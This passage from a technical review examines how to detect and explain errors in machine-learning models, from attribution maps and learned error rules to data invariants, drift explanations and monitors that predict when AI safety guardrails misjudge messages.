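The maps highlighted the tag when a model relied on it. On the dog photographs, however, they highlighted it almost as strongly when the model ignored it, so a developer could not tell from a map whether the model relied on the tag. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blurred background, and TCAV had difficulty with it even when the researchers tested for blur directly.

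A developer who does not suspect a tag may look only at images without one. The researchers compared explanations of the faulty and normal models for such images. With TCAV, they found no significant difference between the models unless the shortcut was among the concepts tested. Most attribution maps differed between the models, with similarity scores between 0.32 and 0.42 for three of the four methods. But a developer has only one of the two models, and a difference between maps does not show that a tag caused it.

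Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a model that recognises dog breeds, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a model before. The researchers told only one of two groups, chosen at random, about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Normal model, told | Faulty model, told |
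|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept method (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranking of training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who knew about possible shortcuts and used TCAV rejected the faulty model. Among people who had not been told about shortcuts, those with attribution maps or TCAV rated the faulty model a point lower than the normal one, while those without explanations rated both the same. But the lower rating was a median of 3, the middle of the scale, and a developer who is unsure about a model may release it anyway.

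Researchers disagree about how far this result extends. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure for directly comparing different types of explanation, and argues that some of them may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. But in *On Detecting Biased Predictions with Post-hoc Explanation Methods*, Ruggeri, Dethise and Canini (2023) observed that explanations often fail to detect individual biased predictions, and warned against relying on them to guarantee that a model is fair.

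Adebayo and colleagues did not test Anchors or LORE. Rules may do better on tables, where every column has a name and a condition such as "race = black" is hard to overlook. On images, rules face two of the same obstacles. Anchors builds its conditions from features of the input it explains, so an X-ray without a marker will not produce a rule about markers. Rules can also refer only to features on a given list. If those features are patches of the image, no rule can refer to blur, or to the differences spread across the whole image that allowed Zech and colleagues' networks to recognise a hospital.

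### Learning error rules from labelled mistakes

A reader of prediction rules has to judge which conditions should not matter. With labels, developers can instead search directly for conditions under which the model is often wrong. Cito, Dillig and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Mispredictions of Machine Learning Models using Rule Induction*, automated this search. Buchwinkler, in *Explaining Mispredictions of Machine Learning Models with Influential Input Features*, a master's thesis that builds on their work, describes the steps:

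1. Run the model on labelled examples and mark each output as right or wrong.
2. List simple conditions that compare one feature with one value, such as "scanner = portable" or "age > 70". For numerical features, choose cut-off values that divide the examples into groups of equal size.
3. Search for the combination of conditions that best picks out the errors. Keep several promising rules at a time, add one condition to a rule, and stop when no addition improves the score.
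4. Set aside the examples that the best rule covers and search the rest for another rule. Stop when the rules together cover the desired share of the errors.

The score in the third step combines precision, recall and length. For an error rule, precision is the share of flagged predictions that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong predictions that the rule flags. Precision has the largest weight, and longer rules lose points because they are harder to read.

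Suppose, to invent an example, that developers have 200 labelled X-rays and the model is wrong on 24 of them, or 12%.

| Scanner | Patient's age | X-rays | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 70 or under | 100 | 4 |
| Fixed | Over 70 | 40 | 3 |
| Portable | 70 or under | 40 | 5 |
| Portable | Over 70 | 20 | 12 |

The search begins with single conditions. "Portable" covers 60 X-rays, including 17 errors, so its precision is 28% and its recall is 71%. "Over 70" also covers 60 X-rays, including 15 errors, so its precision is 25% and its recall is 63%. Combining the two conditions leaves 20 X-rays, including 12 errors, which raises precision to 60% and lowers recall to 50%. The search selects the combined rule because precision has more weight than recall.

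If the developers want to catch at least 60% of the errors, they need another rule. They set aside the 20 X-rays that the first rule flags, which leaves 180 with 12 errors. The best remaining condition is "portable", which flags 40 of these X-rays and catches five errors, with 35 false alarms. Together, the two rules flag every portable X-ray, which raises recall to 71% but lowers precision to 28%.

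### Use at Facebook and a faster search

Cito and colleagues tried their method on models that Facebook used in software engineering. *Efficient Understanding of Machine Learning Model Mispredictions*, a 2025 follow-up by Eberlein, Cito and Grunske, summarises two of the cases. For the Bug2Commit model, the rules showed that long crash reports from Apple's iOS were a major source of errors. Engineers added features to the model, and it made fewer mistakes. For a model that recommended which on-call engineer should handle a problem, the rules pointed to an outdated feature that was distorting the rankings.

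These cases show that engineers can use error rules to repair a model, but the original search for rules was slow, taking more than half an hour on a table of about 50,000 software changes with 28 features. To speed up the search, Eberlein and colleagues train a second model to predict which outputs of the first are wrong. They keep only the three features that contribute most to the second model's predictions, then use small decision trees to find rules with at most two conditions each.

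They compared the two methods on 11 public datasets, with 25 runs on each. The table shows the median results for four of the datasets. The merge-conflict model predicts whether two programmers' changes to the same software will clash.

| Data | Original: precision / recall | Time | New: precision / recall | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge conflicts (Python) | 17% / 48% | 32 min | 34% / 62% | 1.6 s |
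| Hotel bookings | 20% / 88% | 4 min | 20% / 85% | 1.6 s |
| Spam | 38% / 62% | 11 min | 36% / 84% | 12.4 s |
| Heart failure | 47% / 80% | 54 s | 58% / 65% | 0.4 s |

The new method scored significantly higher on ten of the 11 datasets on a measure that combines precision and recall, though the gain on hotel bookings was only one point. When Eberlein and colleagues ran the original search with two to five features, the quality of the rules did not differ significantly, and fewer features took less time. They chose three as a compromise and do not claim that it is best for all data. All the models they explained were random forests, so the results may differ for neural networks.

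Heart failure was the only dataset where more than half of the flagged predictions were wrong. A rule with lower precision can still be useful if the model is rarely wrong on the predictions it doesn't flag. In the X-ray example, 60% of the predictions flagged by the combined rule were wrong, five times the overall error rate of 12%. A rule that flagged X-rays at random would have a precision of 12%, so precision means little without the overall error rate.

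Recall can be misleading in the same way. One rule for the hotel model flagged every booking made between about 8 and 228 days ahead. It caught 85% of the errors, but such a wide range probably includes most bookings, and flagging 85% of all bookings at random would catch about as many.

### Failing groups in images and text

These rules suit tables, where each feature already has a meaning. For images, a condition such as "pixel 4,017 is brighter than 0.3" would be as easy to compute as "age > 70", but people would learn nothing from it.

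One solution is to have people think of possible causes of error and check them against the data, as users do in Errudite, a tool for language models described by Eberlein and colleagues. This takes much more human work than an automatic search, and users may never think of the real cause. Buchwinkler cites a method by Kim and colleagues that automatically generates short rules for image-recognition networks and can significantly raise the rate of correct detections.

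Other methods find the group first and then describe it. Domino, which Eyuboglu and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses a model that represents both images and phrases as points in the same space. It finds clusters of images with many errors, then describes each cluster with the phrases closest to it. A phrase such as "cows on sand" is easy to read, but unlike a logical condition, it does not determine exactly which images belong to the group. Someone has to check that the phrase fits the images in the cluster, and that the model being tested also does worse on other images that match the phrase.

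### Rules found by chance

A search through many conditions will find some that cover unusually many errors by luck. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being wrong on every input. A condition that covers 50 examples will cover five errors on average. About one such condition in 1,000 will cover 13 or more, so a search through 1,000 unrelated conditions is more likely than not to find a rule with a precision of at least 26%. On new examples, the rule's expected precision would be 10%, the same as flagging at random. The test score of a model picked as the best of many tends to be too high for the same reason.

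The number of candidate rules grows quickly with the number of features. With 28 features and ten cut-off values for each, developers can form 560 single conditions, since each value can be an upper or a lower limit. These conditions form more than 150,000 pairs, although many overlap or contradict each other. Three features give only 60 conditions and 1,770 pairs. Eberlein and colleagues give less overfitting as one reason for using so few features. This only partly prevents overfitting, because they choose the three features using labelled errors, and a feature can seem important by chance.

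The remedy is to measure each rule's precision and recall on labelled examples that were not used in the search, as Eberlein and colleagues did. A rule that reached 26% by luck will usually fall back towards 10% on these examples. But if developers test hundreds of rules on them and keep the best, they recreate the same problem.

The examples used for the search should also be new to the model, because a model usually makes few errors on its training data, and those errors may not resemble the ones it makes later. Buchwinkler trained each model on 70% of the data and looked for errors in the other 30%. Developers who also want to test the rules fairly have to divide that 30% again, which leaves fewer errors to learn from.

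### Limits of rules learned from past mistakes

A rule's precision estimates the probability that the model makes an error when the rule's condition is met. This estimate is for the distribution that supplied the labelled mistakes, and it may not hold on others. Testing the rule on new examples from the same source therefore guards against a match that arose by chance, but not against distribution shift.

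In the X-ray example, the rule "portable" had a precision of 28% because a third of the portable X-rays came from patients over 70. At a hospital where only a tenth do, and the error rates in each group are the same, its precision would be

0.9 × 12.5% + 0.1 × 60% = 17%

The combined rule, "portable and over 70", would keep its precision of 60% in this case. Its precision would change if the model's error rate within that group changed, for example because the new hospital had better portable scanners.

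Recall can fall too, because the search can only find patterns in mistakes that the model has already made and someone has labelled. If the new hospital also uses a type of scanner missing from the labelled data, the model may fail on most of that scanner's images without any rule flagging them. Developers would first need to label some of those images before they could learn a new rule for the scanner.

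## Error rules that need no labels from the new data

The rules in the previous section describe where a model went wrong on source data, and a new scanner can make them obsolete. Some conditions look less fragile, such as a contradiction between labels. In the earlier example of a car labelled both "toyota" and "us", at least one label is wrong wherever the car is. Checking for this contradiction still works after a concept shift, which most statistical estimates miss. The check also gives a minimum error rate. If 8% of new images receive contradictory labels, at least 8% of all new images have a wrong label.

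Error detecting and correcting rules build on this idea. Shakarian and colleagues review the framework and give it a mathematical basis. An error detecting rule for a class α has the form:

if the model predicts α, and at least one of the conditions c₁, c₂, … holds, then the prediction is wrong

A correcting rule replaces the label α with another label when a condition holds. Both kinds of rule need only the model's outputs, not its internal parameters, so a hospital could use them to check a model it had bought.

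### Where the conditions come from

People draw up candidate conditions, and an algorithm uses labelled examples to choose among them. The candidates have come from knowledge of the subject, other labels that the model gives the same input, and other models.

In *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification*, Xi, Scaria and colleagues worked with models that use GPS tracks to identify whether a person travelled on foot or by bike, bus, car or train. One of their conditions, based on knowledge of the subject, holds when a track is faster than a limit based on the highest speeds in the training data. The others come from five extra models, each trained to recognise one way of travelling.

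*Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge* (Kricheli, Vo and colleagues, 2024) uses models that give each image a specific label and a general one, such as "T-14" and "tank". For a specific label, the candidate conditions include every general label, and vice versa. The algorithm is not given the relations between labels, but it can learn from the training images that "T-14" combined with any general label other than "tank" indicates an error. In the paper's tests, it recovered most of the true relations this way.

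### Choosing conditions under a cap on lost recall

Dropping every prediction that meets some condition would remove many errors, but also many right answers. Xi and colleagues therefore set a cap, ε, on how much recall a rule may cost. For each class, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Multiply ε by the number of true members of the class. The result is the number of right predictions that the rule may flag.
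2. Among the conditions that would keep the rule within this limit, add the one that brings the number of flagged errors highest.
3. Repeat until no remaining condition fits.

In an invented example, the data contain 1,000 bus trips. The model labels 1,000 trips "bus", and 850 of those labels are correct. With ε at 5%, the rule may flag up to 50 correct labels. To keep the example simple, no trip meets more than one condition.

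| Condition | Wrong "bus" labels flagged | Right "bus" labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The separate bus model rejects the trip | 60 | 30 |
| The separate train model accepts the trip | 50 | 25 |
| The speed is above the limit | 20 | 0 |

The algorithm first adds the bus model's condition, which flags the most errors. Adding the train model's condition would raise the number of correct labels lost to 55, so the algorithm skips it and adds the speed condition. The finished rule flags 80 of the 150 errors and loses 30 correct labels.

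A developer can set a low ε for a class where missed cases are dangerous and a higher one where false alarms are a serious problem. When Xi and colleagues tested their rules on data similar to the training data, recall never fell by more than ε and often fell by much less.

Kricheli and colleagues changed the goal. Their algorithm maximises the F1 score for finding errors, which is high only if both the precision and the recall of the error rule are high:

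F1 = 2 × flagged errors / (all flagged predictions + all errors)

Both rule-learning methods were compared with a neural network trained to predict the first model's errors. The test images came from the same sources as the training images.

| Images | Rules that maximise F1 | Rules with a recall cap | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 83.2% | 82.6% | 80.2% |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 77.8% | 72.8% | 69.0% |
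| OpenImages, 36 classes | 65.8% | 46.5% | 63.7% |

On these data, readable rules found errors at least as well as an unreadable network did, provided that they maximised F1.

### How precision and recall change

Suppose a single condition c holds for 200 of the 1,000 "bus" labels, and 100 of these 200 are wrong. If the developers drop the 200 labels, 800 remain, of which 750 are right. Precision rises from 85% to 93.75%.

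Shakarian and colleagues prove a general formula for this gain:

gain in precision = K × (error rate under c − overall error rate)

K is the share of the class's predictions for which c holds, divided by the share for which it does not. In the example, K is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The error rate is 50% under c and 15% overall, so the gain is 0.25 × (50 − 15) = 8.75 points.

The proof amounts to counting. Let P be the original precision, s the share of predictions that the rule flags, and e the error rate among them. Dropping the flagged predictions removes a share s(1 − e) that were right, and leaves a share 1 − s in total. The new precision is therefore

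(P − s(1 − e)) / (1 − s)

Subtracting P leaves s/(1 − s) × (e − (1 − P)), which is the formula above. Xi and colleagues had derived the same expression from counts of examples. The derivation from probabilities shows that the result does not require the conditions to be independent of the errors or of anything else.

It follows that dropping the flagged predictions raises precision if, and only if, they are wrong more often than the model's predictions for that class as a whole. Recall can only stay the same or fall, because the rule removes labels and adds none:

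loss of recall = (1 − e) × s × (original recall / original precision)

In the example, recall was also 85%, since the model found 850 of the 1,000 bus trips. It falls by 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 10 points, to 75%.

The developers could relabel the 200 trips instead of dropping them, but they might not find a better label. Suppose 100 were bus journeys, 60 were car journeys and 40 were train journeys. No other single label would be right more often than "bus", which is right for half of the trips. If the developers changed all 200 labels to "car", only 30% would be right. Shakarian and colleagues prove that relabelling cannot raise the precision of the new class if the changed labels are right no more often than that class's existing predictions.

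The results on GPS tracks show the same difficulty. For one of the three models, 99.9% of the outputs that the rules flagged were wrong, and the rules found 94% of all errors. Yet relabelling raised its overall accuracy only from 75.1% to 76.3%. Of the other two models, one gained 1.3 points and the other gained nothing. Replacing each flagged label at random with one of the other four would have raised the first model's accuracy by about six points, if both results come from the same test data. The algorithm gained less because it keeps a correcting rule only if the new label would be right more often than the model's usual predictions of that class. This protects precision but leaves most flagged labels uncorrected.

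### The same rule on shifted data

The formula holds on any data, but its numbers may change. Suppose the developers use the bus model in another country, where only 600 of its 1,000 "bus" labels are right, and c now holds for 500 of them. The table compares two possible outcomes with the source data.

| Data | Flagged labels | Error rate under c | Overall error rate | Precision after dropping | Right labels lost |
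|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 200 | 50% | 15% | 93.75% | 100 |
| Target, with 225 flagged errors | 500 | 45% | 40% | 65% | 275 |
| Target, with 175 flagged errors | 500 | 35% | 40% | 55% | 325 |

The condition flags 225 errors, so it indicates errors almost as reliably as before. But far more of the other labels are now wrong, so the margin between the two error rates shrinks from 35 points to five. The developers gain five points of precision but lose 275 correct labels, almost half of those they had.

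With 175 flagged errors, using the rule does harm because 45% of the labels it leaves alone are wrong, a higher rate than among the labels it flags. This is true even though the flagged labels are wrong more than twice as often as the model's "bus" labels were in the source data.

Without target labels, the developers can still see that the rule now flags 50% of the model's "bus" labels instead of 20%. This gives them K and warns them that something has changed. But they don't know either error rate, so they cannot tell whether the rule helps or harms.

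Shakarian and colleagues suggest a partial solution. If tests on several samples show that the error rate under c stays within, say, five points of 50%, the rule should help as long as the model's overall error rate is below 45%. This is easier to check, but developers still have to assume that the new data resemble the samples, and they need a rough idea of the model's overall error rate on the new data.

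### Do contradictions indicate errors everywhere?

Shakarian and colleagues call a condition "distribution invariant" if, on every distribution in a chosen set, the model is no more precise when the condition holds than it is overall. Dropping the predictions that meet the condition would then not lower precision on any of those distributions. They concede that the definition may seem demanding but say, without proof, that contradictory labels and the configuration of the sensor are two kinds of condition that meet it.

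The sensor is the easier example to doubt, since another hospital may have excellent portable scanners and old fixed ones.

Logic guarantees that one of two contradictory labels is wrong, but it does not determine which one. A contradiction may therefore fail the definition, which applies to one class at a time. Suppose a model labels 1,000 cars in a new country "toyota", and 700 of these labels are right. It also labels 200 of the 1,000 cars "us". In 160 of these 200 cases, perhaps because the model has trouble with the country of origin, the make is right and the country is wrong. The "toyota" labels then have an error rate of 20% when the contradiction occurs and 30% overall. Dropping the 200 labels would lower precision from 70% to 67.5%, so the contradiction is not a distribution-invariant condition for "toyota".

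A weaker guarantee still holds. Each contradiction involves at least one wrong label, so the two labels' error rates among the contradictory cases add up to at least 100%, and at least one of those rates is 50% or higher. If both labels are right more than half the time overall, at least one of them is therefore wrong more often in contradictory cases than overall. Which label this is can change between distributions, and identifying it requires true labels.

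Developers can avoid the problem by treating make and country as a single answer. A contradictory answer is then always wrong, whatever the data distribution, so rejecting it can never lower the precision of the combined answers. In this example, however, developers also reject 160 correct makes along with the wrong countries. The constraint also has to stay true. If "us" referred to the country of assembly, for instance, the two labels would not contradict each other.

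### Errors without a contradiction

A model can mistake one type of tank for another without contradicting itself, because it gives both types the general label "tank". Kricheli and colleagues' results show how common such errors are. The last column of the table is an upper limit, which assumes that every image with contradictory labels had a wrong specific label.

| Images | Wrong specific label | Contradictory labels | Largest share of wrong specific labels that contradictions could reveal |
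|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 45.7% | 7.8% | 17% |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 14.2% | 1.2% | 8% |
| OpenImages, 36 classes | 42.3% | 3.0% | 7% |

The rules nevertheless reached an F1 of 83% on the military vehicles, so they must have found at least 71% of the errors. Most of the errors they found must have met conditions other than a contradiction between the model's own labels, such as disagreement with another model.

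Disagreement between two models also proves that at least one of them is wrong, whatever the distribution, but the error may be in the second model rather than the main one. Kricheli and colleagues compared the main model with weaker models trained on the same data. If a weaker model makes many errors on new data while the main model stays accurate, the rule will flag many correct answers.

Contradictions are also useful in training. Kricheli and colleagues retrained their models with a penalty for outputs that broke the learned rules. Accuracy on the specific military labels rose from 54.4% to 62.4%, and the share of images with contradictory outputs fell from 7.8% to 5.4%, but most errors still involved no contradiction.

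### Conditions learned from the model's own representations

Other conditions depend on what people know about a scene. *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (Leiva, Ma and colleagues, 2026) criticises hand-written conditions such as "the centre of the pedestrian's box lies on the street". Checking this one requires a map of where the streets are in the image, which may not exist for a disaster area. Conditions based on the usual size of an object also depend on the scene. The paper follows earlier work on aerial images, in which Leiva and colleagues learned error rules for each of several models from that model's training data and used contradictions between the models on new scenes.

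Their alternative uses embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a neural network represents each object it detects:

1. For each model and class, sort the embeddings of the training detections into three clusters and store the centre of each. With four classes, every model has 12 centres.
2. For a new detection, measure the distance from its embedding to all 12 centres.
3. Use a random forest, trained on which of the model's training detections were wrong, to convert the distances into a probability of error.
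4. Give the rule learner conditions of the form "the probability of error is at least τ", for a range of thresholds τ.

The system assigns a high probability of error to a vehicle whose embedding lies far from the stored vehicles or close to the stored pedestrians. The only outside knowledge it still uses is that one object cannot belong to two classes.

With this method, developers don't need to guess why a model will fail. But the rules lose much of their appeal, because a condition such as "the probability of error is at least 0.7" gives a person no more to check or dispute than a confidence score does. Using logical rules also doesn't guarantee that distances learned from training images will indicate errors in a new scene. Developers can still add conditions by hand where they know enough to write them.

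### Rules inferred from the training data

Developers can also base rules on regularities in the data instead of patterns in the model's errors. *Do Machine Learning Models Learn Statistical Rules Inferred from Data?* (2023) presents SQRL, a system that derives such rules from a model's training data without supervision, then counts how often the model breaks them. Across images, tables and text, SQRL produced up to 300,000 rules for a dataset and found up to 158,000 violations by leading models of the time. Adapting the models during use to follow the rules cut violations by up to 68.7% and improved performance by up to 32% in relative terms.

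Violating a statistical rule is weaker evidence of an error than a contradiction is, because statistical rules have exceptions. If each of 100 rules holds for 99.9% of correct outputs, and the exceptions are independent, almost 10% of correct outputs will break at least one rule.

The larger worry is that a rule may hold only in the source data. If nearly every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, "a picture of a cow contains grass" is an accurate rule about those pictures. But the rule would flag an error when a model correctly recognised a cow on a beach, and adapting the model to break fewer rules could make it rely more on grass to recognise cows. The gains reported for SQRL show that many of its rules were useful on the data tested, but these are the best figures across several tasks and don't show how well a typical rule would work after a shift in the data.

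*ExTuNe* (Fariha, Tiwari and colleagues, 2020) checks the inputs instead of the outputs. Its data invariants are relations between columns that hold throughout a reference table. Suppose the training data have two columns, and the rows are (1, 10), (2, 20) and (4, 40). The second value is always ten times the first. A new row (10, 100) fits this relation, although an ordinary outlier detector would flag it because it lies far from the others. The row (3, 12) lies among the training rows but breaks the relation. If the correct answer depended on the second column but the model had learned to use ten times the first, the model would probably be right on (10, 100) and wrong on (3, 12).

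The system finds such relations by looking for weighted sums of the columns where the sum hardly varies in the reference data. It requires each sum to stay within four standard deviations of its average, and the sums that vary least count the most towards a row's violation score. The system then explains the violation by replacing values in the row with their column averages. A value is fully responsible if replacing it alone restores the relation. If the system has to replace one other value as well, the responsibility is a half.

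In a demonstration, Fariha and colleagues learned invariants from people without cardiovascular disease and applied them to people with it. Blood pressure was the main source of violations, followed by weight, cholesterol and smoking. These explanations make medical sense, but they describe how the two groups differ and can't show whether a model misdiagnosed the patients. Fariha and colleagues report elsewhere that models do tend to be inaccurate on rows that break the invariants. But a model that uses the right column will still be correct on (3, 12), and a change in the labels alone breaks no invariant because the inputs stay the same.

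### Rules that explain a drift

After a monitor raises an alarm, rules may help people understand what changed. In *Explaining Concept Drift via Neuro-Symbolic Rules*, Basci, Greco and colleagues trained a network to classify celebrities' faces as male or female, using a set of photographs that excluded men wearing earrings. The network was 98% accurate on photographs similar to those in the training set but 89% accurate on photographs of men with earrings.

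Basci and colleagues fitted one decision tree to the gender classifier's outputs and another to the distinction between old and new photographs, rather than comparing rules from before and after the change. Both trees used human-labelled attributes such as "beard" and "lipstick". A photograph with earrings, a beard and no lipstick was "not male" under one rule in the first tree and "new" under one rule in the second. They then counted how often each attribute appeared in the rule that applied to a photograph. In both trees, that rule included "earrings" for 19% of the ordinary photographs and all of the new ones.

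The rules correctly pointed to earrings, but they described the classifier badly on the new photographs that caused the alarm. Every classifier rule that mentions earrings gives "not male", so the rules would label all of these photographs "not male", but the network labelled 89% of them "male". The rules can therefore have matched the network on only about 11% of these photographs, compared with about 90% of photographs overall. The tree's training data contained no men with earrings, so it gave no evidence of how the network would label them.

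The method also depends on having correct attributes. Basci and colleagues tried two automatic ways of recognising them from the network's internal signals. On the new photographs, both had an accuracy of 0% for earrings, the attribute that explained the change. Basci and colleagues put this down to the small size of men's earrings. Another cause may be that the training photographs contained no men with earrings. An explanation built on the network's own signals can therefore miss the same things the network misses.

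### Too few training errors to learn from

A model usually makes few errors on its training data. Suppose the bus model assigns 1,000 "bus" labels in training and 990 are correct. A condition holds for 60 of those 1,000 labels, of which six are wrong. Using the condition to flag errors would discard 54 correct labels, so the algorithm rejects it if the cap is 50. On new data, the same condition might hold for 100 labels, of which 60 are wrong. It would then catch 60 errors and discard only 40 correct labels, but the developers would not be using it because the algorithm rejected it on the training data.

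One solution is again to learn the rules from labelled examples that the model was not trained on, which Xi and colleagues' method allows, but this leaves a smaller sample. If a model is 90% accurate on 2,000 such examples, it makes 200 errors, or about 20 per class if there are ten classes. With so few errors, the method is more likely to find rules that fit only by chance.

There is also some evidence that training errors can be enough to learn useful rules. Xi and colleagues learned rules from their models' training data, as did Kricheli and colleagues, and both sets of rules still found errors in test data. However, the models' test accuracies do not show how many errors they had made in training, so it is unclear whether training errors were very scarce in these experiments.

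Known constraints, SQRL's rules and data invariants avoid the difficulty because none requires the model to have made an error. But without errors, developers cannot measure how often a violation means that the model is wrong. Even plenty of labelled source data may not help with data invariants, because almost every source row satisfies them and there are hardly any violations to check.

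## Whether error rules hold on new data

An error rule helps on new data only if the predictions it flags are wrong more often than the model's predictions on that data overall. Researchers can test this by learning the rules from one labelled dataset, applying them to another, and only then looking at the second dataset's labels.

### Six detectors in simulated weather

Leiva and colleagues ran such a test on MDS-A, a set of aerial images from a simulator that can add weather to a city. They trained six object detectors, which find the objects in an image and label each one as a pedestrian, vehicle, nature or construction. They trained one detector on images without weather effects and each of the others on images with one effect: rain, snow, fog, dust or falling maple leaves.

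The 15 test sets mixed all five effects. In the mildest sets, every effect had an intensity between 0 and 0.4, out of a maximum of 1. In the two most severe sets, every effect had an intensity above 0.6.

The team learned error rules for each detector from that detector's own training data. Flagging a label usually costs recall, but here another detector may supply a label for the same object. Suppose the dust detector labels a car in fog "pedestrian" and the fog detector labels it "vehicle". If a rule flags the dust detector's label, the correct one remains. The system combines the detectors as follows:

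1. Collect the labels from all six detectors and drop those that the error rules flag.
2. For each detector and each class, decide whether to accept that detector's labels for that class.
3. Choose the combination of decisions that keeps the most labels while the amount of contradiction stays within a limit, δ. An object labelled both "vehicle" and "pedestrian" is a contradiction.
4. If an object still has several labels, keep the one whose detector was most confident.

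Leiva and colleagues tried an exact method, which finds the best combination, and a faster search that goes through the detectors and classes one at a time. With the fourth step included, the exact method had the highest F1 and accuracy on every test set. F1 here combines the precision and recall of the final labels, not of the error rules. On average, its F1 was 13.6% higher than the best single detector's, and its accuracy was 16.6% higher.

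These gains are relative. On one of the most severe sets, F1 rose 17%, from 0.18 to 0.21, but the system still missed or mislabelled most objects.

The F1 and accuracy averages are probably not separate evidence either. If accuracy means correct labels divided by the total of correct, wrong and missing labels, it equals F1 / (2 − F1), so any gain in F1 also raises accuracy. The faster search's results on one test set fit this formula, with an F1 of 0.61 and an accuracy of 0.44.

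The comparison is unfair to the combined system in one respect. Identifying the best single detector on new data requires labels, so a user without them could easily pick a worse one.

### Where target labels came back in

The system has two settings, δ and ε, where ε caps how much a rule may reduce recall. Leiva and colleagues tried 11 values of δ from 0.01 to 1. On one of the mild test sets, the exact method did best with δ between 0.1 and 0.3 and ε between 0.1 and 0.5. They found these ranges by scoring the results against the test labels. If the reported gains come from the best-scoring settings, a user who has to choose settings without labels should expect smaller gains.

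The faster search depends less on such choices. For each detector and class, it tries several values of ε and takes the one that adds the most labels within the limit δ, which requires no true labels. Its results on the same test set hardly changed once δ exceeded about 0.2, roughly the highest level of contradiction in the data. Above that level the limit excludes nothing, and the search favours the mildest version of each rule because mild rules leave more labels. A user could therefore set δ high, but the stable results there are little evidence that stricter rules would work.

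Leiva and colleagues also used the target labels to match detections. Six detectors draw slightly different boxes around the same car, and the system can find a contradiction only if those boxes are matched to one object. In the tests, each detector's boxes were matched to the true objects in the labelled images. A disaster area has no such labels, so the system would have to match the boxes with one another, and mistakes in matching could create false contradictions or hide real ones.

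### Rules or several models?

Several models together often do better than one, even without rules. Leiva and colleagues do not report running the same search on the same six detectors without the rules, so their results do not show how much the rules contributed.

On the severe set, the system reached an F1 of 0.21, compared with 0.05 for a majority vote of the detectors. Voting may be a weak comparison in severe weather, though, because most detectors could miss an object that one of them still finds.

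The "TB" (tie-breaker) column in an appendix table apparently gives the results of always accepting the most confident detector's label. These were worse than the best single detector's results on 14 of the 15 sets, so confidence alone probably does not explain the system's gains. The remaining possible explanations are the rules and the choice of which detectors to trust for which classes, and the search could make that choice without any rules. The system performed better in the new weather than its parts did, but the results do not show whether rules learned in one kind of weather still identified errors in another.

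### Movement types missing from training

The rules that Xi and colleagues learned for GPS tracks detected errors made by LRCN, the best earlier model of this kind, with an F1 of 0.875. The rules detected 78% of all errors, and 99.6% of the outputs they flagged were wrong. LRCN was wrong on about 25% of the test tracks, so flagging every output would have given an F1 of only 0.40.

This is a strong result, but it only shows that the rules work on new tracks from the same collection as the training tracks. The researchers kept the training and test sets from overlapping, whereas in earlier studies parts of one journey could appear in both.

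Xi and colleagues then removed all walking and driving from the training data and tested the models on data that included both. The rules, learned from the same reduced training data, raised the accuracy of the three models by 6.4%, 8.5% and 7.8%. These may be relative gains, since elsewhere they report a rise from 0.747 to 0.760 as 1.7%.

It is not obvious how accuracy could rise, because a model trained without any walks cannot output "walk", and rules learned from the same data cannot correct a label to "walk" either. Xi and colleagues attribute the rise to the detection of errors. Either the rules led to more corrections among the other journeys, or the scoring counted "unknown" as a correct answer for a walk or a drive.

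Such rules could plausibly detect new types of movement because the main model must choose one of the types it was trained on, while the extra single-type models can each reject a track. If the main model labels a walk "bike" and the separate bike model rejects it, the disagreement suggests an error, even when the training data contains no examples of walking.

However, the test also makes errors easier to find. A model trained on neither walks nor drives misclassifies all of them, so even a rule that flagged tracks at random would be right more often than before. To show that the rules still identify errors better than chance, researchers would need the error rates of flagged and unflagged tracks in this test, not just the change in accuracy.

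Labels from the missing types helped more. When Xi and colleagues gave the rule learner 20% of the samples from the two types, all three models reached 65% accuracy, an improvement of 17% to 18%. The team built the method for a US government programme that analyses movement in unfamiliar places, but had no labelled data from that application to test it on.

### Predicting the errors of safety filters

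*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested error prediction on new data more thoroughly, though without readable rules. It studied guardrails, filters that classify messages to an AI system as harmful or harmless. If a company promises its customers that no employee will read their messages, nobody can label the guardrail's decisions as right or wrong.

The researchers trained separate models, called monitors, to predict whether a guardrail's decision was right. They used 13 public datasets, which included harmful requests, attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, and ordinary questions. They tested on each dataset in turn after training on the other 12. The table shows how often each monitor correctly judged a guardrail's decision, averaged over the 13 datasets.

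| Monitor | Granite Guardian | Qwen3Guard | GPT-OSS-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (trust every decision) | 58% | 68% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 with ten examples, best version | 84% | 79% | 83% |
| Phi-4, fine-tuned | 73% | 76% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1, fine-tuned | 64% | 65% | 68% |
| Small network on text embeddings | 73% | 71% | 70% |
| Small network on privacy-protecting codes | 59% | 67% | 72% |

GPT-5.4, a large language model given instructions and ten labelled decisions, transferred best. Phi-4, a smaller model trained further on thousands of such decisions, improved results for all three guardrails. Llama 3.1 made results slightly worse for two of them. The network given only coded fingerprints of the messages, which protect privacy even from other programs, added little for two guardrails and three points for the third.

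The averages don't show how much results differed between datasets. With Qwen3Guard, the best version of GPT-5.4 did better than trusting every decision on only six of the 13 datasets, so a user whose messages resembled those in the other seven would have gained nothing by using it.

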